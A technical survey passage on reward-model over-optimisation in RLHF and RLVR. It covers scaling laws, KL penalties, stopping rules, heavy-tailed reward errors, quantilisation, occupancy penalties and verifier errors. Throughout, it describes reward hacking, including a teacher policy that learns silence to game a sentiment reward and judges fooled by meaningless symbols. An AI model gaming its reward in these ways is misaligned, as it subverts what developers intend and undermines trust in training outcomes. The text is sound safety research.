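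Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to 1,000 samples and then found that it held up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less certain. They chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, but its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes. They found no good formula for the proxy score.

Larger proxy reward models delayed the decline in the gold score. In the reinforcement-learning fits, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size and $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, whereas training on four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training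 than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement in proxy score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. In a post on best-of-$n$ sampling, OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and warned that "not all nats are equal". A KL limit that is safe for one training method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

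Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range that the reward model saw in training. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so that the reward model keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

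In real RLHF, people's choices can differ from what they actually want, for instance when a response only looks correct. Gao and colleagues' setup excluded this gap because their gold model was correct by definition, and they name this as the main limitation of their work. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

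### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a stronger penalty, the KL divergence levelled off sooner, but the curves of gold score against KL divergence coincided for all penalty strengths. A run that levelled off at a given KL divergence because of the penalty had about the same gold score as an unpenalised run passing through that KL divergence, so they described the effect as similar to early stopping.

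There is a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance. Imagine an ideal training method in which every update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta R}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $T$ updates the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{\eta T R(x)}$$

which is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty of strength $1/\eta T$. The longer the training, the weaker the equivalent penalty, just as early stopping in regression matches an L2 penalty of strength one over the training time. PPO follows this path only roughly. It estimates its updates from samples, and any change in the weights alters the probabilities of many responses at once.

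In the experiment, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs at the same KL divergence, so the resemblance did not extend to proxy scores. This is expected mathematically, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy score that any policy can reach at its KL divergence. The penalty discourages changes that increase KL divergence without increasing proxy reward. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable extra gold reward, so the gap between the two scores widened.

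Gao also presented the paper on an online forum, under the name leogao, in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, and readers there questioned the comparison. One pointed out that the penalised and early-stopped policies have different proxy scores, so they are not the same even though the gold model happens to rate them equally. The reader expected the equivalence to fail for a large, well-trained proxy, because improving the score on a proxy close to the gold model should also improve the gold score. leogao had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same distance and that those steps might add some further exploitation of the proxy. Another reader asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence. The reply was that the claim rests on the overlap of the gold curves, that the result is sensitive to training settings, and that the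 authors were less confident in it than in the rest of the paper. The same reader asked how far apart the two kinds of policy were, but leogao did not have the data to hand.

The unpenalised runs were also regularised, because PPO keeps each new policy close to a recent one, which slows its drift from the starting point. Gao and colleagues write that they don't know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

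Other work conflicts with this finding. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the penalty in stages gave better gold scores than a constant penalty, and that periodically replacing the reference policy was better still. If the gold score depended only on KL divergence, these changes would at most alter how far a run goes. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to improve on early stopping, but poor evidence that it always fails to.

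Early stopping on a proxy reward also needs a signal for when to stop, and scoring held-out prompts with the same proxy can't provide one. One remedy in the textbook is to split the preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, and use only one of the models to train the policy. When the second model's score stops rising, the policy has begun to exploit quirks of the first. This detects errors that come from the particular sample of comparisons. If something misled the raters in both halves, both models would learn the same error and the check would miss it.

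A reader in the forum discussion suggested that regularisation might be the general solution to Goodhart's law. Someone replied that it probably helps a lot, but fails when the simplest generalisation of the training data is a bad one or when the data are wrong. Weight decay has the same weakness, according to the account of grokking.

### A geometric explanation and a stopping rule

Gao and colleagues described how the true reward falls but did not derive the pattern. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a cause in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a proxy reward at random, mixed them in different proportions to make proxies of varying quality, and optimised each proxy with gradually weaker regularisation. They rescaled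 the true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. They measured the Goodhart effect as the drop from the highest true reward at any level of optimisation to the true reward at full optimisation.

The drop was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure doesn't indicate how often real proxies fail, because it counts even tiny drops and the rewards were random rather than attempts to describe a goal. It does show that the effect can occur without a neural network or a learned reward model.

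The explanation describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and adding the results gives the expected reward, which is therefore a linear function of the frequencies. The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides and corners. Optimising a proxy means moving through this region in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

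A simple example shows how optimising a proxy reward can go wrong. Let $x$ measure the accuracy of a model's answers and $y$ their length, with both starting at 0 and limited to between −1 and 1. The proxy reward is $2x+y$, but the true reward is $2x-y$ because users dislike long answers.

| Stage | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
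| Accuracy reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Full optimisation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first the policy moves straight in the direction of the proxy, and the true reward rises because the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra length. Once accuracy reaches its limit, only longer answers can raise the proxy further, and the true reward falls. In general, if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the path meets the boundary of the region. The path turns at each boundary, and after any turn the true reward may start to fall. More optimisation means more turns, and a larger angle between the rewards makes such a fall more likely at each turn.

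Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. If the current direction of movement is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, the proxy reward rises by $\cos\varphi$ times the length of the proxy vector per unit of distance. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ to the movement, and it falls if that exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$, so the rule is to stop as soon as

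$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\;\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

In the example, the angle is 53 degrees, its sine is 0.8, and the length of the proxy vector is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy rises at a rate of 2.24 on the first stretch and 1 on the second. The rule therefore stops training at the turn, where the true reward is highest.

The guarantee is that no true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy has fallen by the time training stops. If the rate of gain keeps decreasing along the path, as it does for the steepest route, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case reward of any point on the path. In the example, training with a KL penalty towards the starting policy reaches a true reward of at most 1.18, at a penalty strength of about 1.2. It lengthens the answers well before accuracy has reached its limit.

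The rule can stop too early. Some users might care mostly about detail, with a true reward of $0.4x+2.2y$, which is also 53 degrees from the proxy. Stopping at the turn gives these users 1.5, but continuing would have given them 2.6. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

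The rule also depends on a correct value for $\theta$. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The rule also needs the frequency of every action in every state, which must be estimated by sampling in any large environment. A language model has far too many possible responses to calculate these frequencies exactly, and the experiments did not include a language model. In principle, the rule still has an advantage over the KL penalty because it uses an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be.

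### Newer versions of the experiment

Some later methods removed the reward model. The formula for the optimal policy implies that the reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The curve $d(a-b\log d)$ fitted quality, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic. A correction for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

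Another remedy is to collect new preferences as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, cover equal parts of the distance $d$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with one round. The second round then adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 or 160 million. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains became small after the third round, which roughly fits the logarithm. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, because policies carried over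 from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had already over-optimised.

Their KL penalty had a strength of only 0.0001. At that strength, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.01 higher, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one $e^{100}$ times more likely than the other. The optimum with the penalty is therefore almost the same as the optimum without it, and the fixed length of 6,000 steps per round probably did more to keep the policy near its reference.

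The largest recent revision is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. In their theoretical model, gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the improvement over the reference policy is at most

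$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the square-root rule for normally distributed rewards. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. They conclude that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

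To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with the square root of $\log M$, which explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger ones. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, although the fits were slightly worse.

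Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, and reweighted the same samples to imitate the optimum under a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies. They list human preferences and policy training as future work. Their theory also explains a plateau better than a decline. In the construction they use to show that the limit is achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The budget rule therefore deals with a shortage of data but does not protect against preferences that are consistently wrong, for which the safe distance could be much shorter than the logarithm of the amount of data suggests.

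The policy's distance from its starting point may also be the wrong quantity to limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of response found in the reward model's training data. With that method, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where policies with a KL penalty had already begun to over-optimise. This supports Gao and colleagues' explanation of the decline, since how far a policy can move without harm depends on whether the reward model has data on the kinds of response the policy moves towards.

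*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a policy kept closer to the reference still maximises the same wrong reward. It recommends correcting the reward for its uncertainty instead. It also notes that several large training runs on reasoning problems, where fixed rules check the answers, have dropped the KL penalty, and that some developers argue a large divergence is acceptable when reasoning improves.

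## Bad policies that stay close to the reference model

The KL penalty is meant to limit harm by keeping a policy close to its reference policy. However, KL divergence is an average over all of the policy's responses, so a very rare response can become thousands of times more likely and hardly affect it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of reward error, a policy can reach any level of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence while its true reward stays the same.

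### Rare responses with extreme scores

The proxy reward $U=V+X$ is the sum of the true reward $V$ and an error $X$. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A tail is light if the probability of an error above $x$ eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a>0$, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy if the probability falls more slowly than every such exponential, as it does for financial returns.

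Suppose that under the reference policy, errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A new policy could raise the total probability of these responses to $10/t$, or one in 1,000, and leave the relative frequencies of all the others unchanged. Each of the boosted responses has an error above $t$, so together they add at least

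$$\frac{10}{t}\times t=10$$

to the mean reward. (The actual increase is about 20, because errors above $t$ average $2t$ in this distribution.) With $p=10/t$ and $q=1/t^2$, the KL divergence is

$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

At $t=10{,}000$, the KL divergence is 0.0115 − 0.0010, or about 0.01 nats. The table compares the KL divergence for the same change under a heavy tail and under a light tail, where errors exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

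| Threshold $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain in mean reward, and this divergence can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The same holds for larger gains, which come from replacing the 10 with a larger number. With a light tail, a limit on KL divergence always limits the mean reward. If the true reward has a light tail, it can therefore hardly improve at a KL divergence near zero, so almost all of the extra proxy reward is error.

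The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty fails here too. It divides by the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ under the reference policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite however strong the penalty is, so the penalised reward has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The reason is that the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by

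$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the first factor raises the true reward as much as it would if there were no error. The error also rises, but this does not lower the true reward.

If the error depends on the true reward, the guarantee can fail even when the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a random error with standard deviation 2, and all others get an exact score. The highest scores nearly all go to responses in this middle range, because only these can have large errors. As the selection threshold rises, the true reward of the selected responses therefore stops growing. The paper gives its limit as 0, but with a normal tail it approaches 1, the top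 of the middle range.

Dependence between the goal and the error does not always cause such a failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where the two are jointly normal and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stricter, whatever the correlation. A decline like the one in the gold-reward experiment therefore requires a less regular relationship, in which errors grow particularly large on poor responses.

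To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02.

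Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think the over-optimisation in the gold-reward experiment probably came from errors that were not independent of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked with flawed rewards, and that future rewards may have heavier tails. Clipping the reward to keep it bounded avoids the problem, but a trading system with clipped profits, for example, would get no extra reward for gains above the upper limit and no extra penalty for losses below the lower one.

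The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but not that training finds them. In the example, training would have to sample a one-in-100-million response before reinforcing it. This would be less of an obstacle for a policy that can deliberately search for such responses.

### Capping the increase for each response

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely any single response can become. A quantiliser ranks everything the reference policy might do by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and samples from it in proportion to the original probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed formula in which options above the cut-off become $1/q$ times as likely and none gains more than that. With $q=1\%$, the one-in-100-million responses could rise to at most one in a million, compared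 with one in 1,000 under the policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The quantiliser's own KL divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, which is over 400 times larger, yet it gives much better protection against this failure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The $q$ that provides this protection also limits how much the policy can improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that restricting the amount of optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. Making $q$ very small does not necessarily help either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and some further conditions hold, stricter selection eventually brings the average true reward back to that of the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted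 Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilising agent could set its own threshold.

Quantilisation also assumes that the reference policy is trustworthy, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For language models, the usual answer is that it comes from imitating people.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose a human demonstrator never takes a certain action, and an imitator with limited data gives it a probability of 1%. The imitation is good, since the demonstrator is only 0.01 nats from the imitator. But a policy that always takes the action is 4.6 nats from the imitator and infinitely far from the demonstrator.

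More data would lower the 1%, but Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator keeps some probability on certain behaviour however much data it has. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. The argument goes as follows:

1. For any hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until a particular event happens and predicts reward-maximising behaviour from then on.
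2. The variant's program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for actions that score well. Its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original hypothesis.
3. Until the event happens for the first time, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that switches to this behaviour pays at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats in total, however long it continues.

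If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the switch would add at most 21 nats to the KL divergence. A policy under a KL limit could imitate people until something new happens, which adds no divergence, and then use its allowance to make the switch. The argument is strongest for simple behaviour, because a short description means a small $\Delta$. Extra data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have occurred, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

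No computer can run this ideal imitator, and a neural network does not weigh every possible program. The theorem matters only if near-maximal reward is harmful, as Cohen and colleagues expect when the reward is imperfect. It does not show that current language models will fail this way, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a small experiment.

### The silent teacher

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained with PPO wrote the teacher's side. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and Mixtral was also the reference policy.

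Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual per-token KL penalty but could not find a good strength for it. Either the policy found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They then built a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode into the policy, which set how much of the budget to use on each token. Those budgets average 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token.

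With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Silent turns take up few tokens, so many of them fit into one episode and their rewards add up. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or for silence in every turn, but the teacher still used almost all of it to move towards silence.

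Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. This matches the one-off increase in the theorem. A low KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the episode and kept the total KL budget the same, the average per token halved, but empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

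GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy with the larger budget, where the base model is treated as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 | 14.3 |

A policy within 10 nats of its reference can, in every episode, behave in a way that the reference does in only about one episode in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a worried student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from the human data than from Mixtral, as expected from the argument about imitators.

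The experiment covers one simple environment, with an obviously poor reward and seven training runs, one of which was discarded because it had learned too little. It also doesn't test the theory's step that reward-maximising behaviour is simple to describe, because silence is a simple behaviour in itself. The results do support the more practical claim that a policy can use a small KL budget to push a language model into a simple pattern that the model then continues by itself.

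### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator considers only the hypotheses that still have enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0%.

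These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If the cut-off is low enough, there is a high probability that the set contains the correct hypothesis about the demonstrator. When it does, the imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Requests for help become rare over time.

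Nobody can yet build this imitator, because the exact version has to weigh every computable hypothesis and no known practical approximation keeps the guarantee. An ensemble of language models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because it might lack the hypothesis that would rule out a harmful action. The method would also limit how far a system could improve on human behaviour.

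### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

The teacher experiment involved many turns, and in such settings small differences in each action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a policy that controls insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. If the policy gives slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy, its actions remain similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

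A proxy reward is considered reasonable, or $r$-correlated, if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ across the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes there. The proxy can be completely wrong elsewhere. On this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy optimised for average speed has its cars block a motorway on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

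Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often a policy takes each action $a$ in each situation $s$. These are the frequencies in Karwowski and colleagues' geometric explanation, known as the occupancy measure $\mu$. They measure the change from the reference policy's occupancy $\mu_0$ by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a))^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

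Dividing by $\mu_0$ makes the penalty very large when a policy often does what the reference policy almost never does. In the heavy-tail example, raising the probability from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 gives a KL divergence of 0.01 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100, which stays at 100 for higher thresholds.

The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $g$ be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

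$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. A policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain, because the lower bound is negative.

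The guarantee requires finite standard deviations, so it does not cover the heaviest tails. If errors exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, the chi-squared divergence produced by the same change would be $100/\sqrt t$ and would again fall to zero as $t$ grows.

The chi-squared divergence is also harder to compute than a KL penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the situations the policy encounters from those the reference policy encounters, and estimate the divergence from its output. They tested the method in four simulators and on RLHF, using a set-up like the gold-reward experiment's. Occupancy and action penalties are equivalent when the policy gives a single response to a prompt, so the RLHF test compares only KL and chi-squared.

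The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The last column uses the better of two versions, one that counts only situations and one that counts situations together with actions.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
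| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic: speed instead of commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic: ignores political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Glucose: cost of insulin put before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes: pays for the appearance of watered plants | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF: smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

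Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, policies trained with the KL penalty on actions performed hardly differently from the reference, while those trained with the occupancy penalty clearly improved on it. With the occupancy penalty, performance in the glucose simulator came close to the −43.4 reached by training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it remained far from the equivalent figure of −2.65. Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well in the glucose simulator and slightly better in the pandemic one. The difference on RLHF is small compared with the variation between runs.

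Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer would not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation:

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.375. They trained policies to maximise this quantity and chose the assumed correlation that gave the best worst-case result. These policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is unsurprising because the policies were trained to maximise worst-case reward.

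They also found that the discriminator in the original method received too few updates to detect unfamiliar situations reliably, so policies still visited some that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward. An occupancy penalty therefore depends on a learned model, which can have errors.

### When the reference policy is poor

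All these methods keep a policy near its reference, so they work best when the reference policy is already good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies cases where it is not. In the paper's version of the tomato task, for example, the reference policy waters only some of the plants. A strong penalty keeps the trained policy from watering the rest, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

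One reward-repair method uses the reference policy for comparison instead of as a limit. It trains a policy on the proxy, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and the reference policy's, learns a correction to add to the reward, and repeats the process with the corrected reward. In the same four simulators, this did better than the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. The comparison with the penalties is uneven because they do not use the preferences that the repair method receives. The preferences were also simulated from the true reward, and each result averages only three runs.

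The repair method still needs regularisation, but applies it to the reward. When the proxy already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, a penalty keeps the correction for both close to zero. When the ranking is wrong, the penalty applies only to the correction for the preferred behaviour, so training mostly lowers the other's score. Without these penalties, results were worse and less stable in all four simulators.

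## Training against imperfect judges and verifiers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks where responses can be checked directly, without a reward model trained to predict what people would prefer. A verifier, which is a program or model that accepts or rejects each response, supplies the reward. For example, a program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run generated code on a set of tests. When a correct answer can take many forms, as with proofs, developers often use a second language model as the verifier and call it a judge.

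In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and training changes each response's probability according to its reward minus the group's average. If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the average is 0.25. The update raises the probability of the two accepted responses with a weight of 0.75 each and lowers the probability of the other six with a weight of 0.25 each. If the verifier accepts all eight, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

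Verifiers make mistakes. A test suite can pass a program that handles only the tested cases, and a rule that checks only the final answer accepts a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) also cites judges that accepted meaningless symbols or a generic opening phrase as a correct response.

### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

RLHF uses a KL penalty mainly because the reward model has learned only from responses like the reference policy's. A rule that compares final answers applies the same check to every response, however unusual, so the penalty is less useful as a safeguard. It still slows training and keeps the policy close to a model that may rarely solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 omitted the penalty for these reasons, while Moonshot kept it for Kimi K2 to stabilise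 training.

In their own experiments with rule-checked answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a KL penalty lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 52.1% to 44.2%. It made little difference for a model with 1.5 billion (72.4% against 72.9%). They did not tune the strength of the penalty for this task, so a weaker one might have reduced accuracy less.

### How an ideal KL penalty treats wrong answers

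Under a KL penalty, the best policy weights each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. The verifier gives every response it accepts the same reward of 1, including those it accepts by mistake, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two accepted responses stays the same as before training.

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers are correct, 10% are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects the remaining 60%.

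| $\beta$ | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 25% | under 0.01% | 25% |

Li and colleagues describe this as a filter. Training removes rejected answers but cannot change the mix of accepted ones, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same as in the reference policy. They call this share, averaged over prompts, the hack fraction.

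Pooling the responses to all prompts can hide this. Prompts with low pass rates gain the most accepted answers during training, and a larger share of their accepted answers may be wrong. If so, the share of wrong answers among all accepted answers rises even when it stays the same for each prompt. In the experiment below, filtering alone would have raised this pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

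### Why shared weights change the mix

Real training takes gradient steps on weights that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty. An update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on others.

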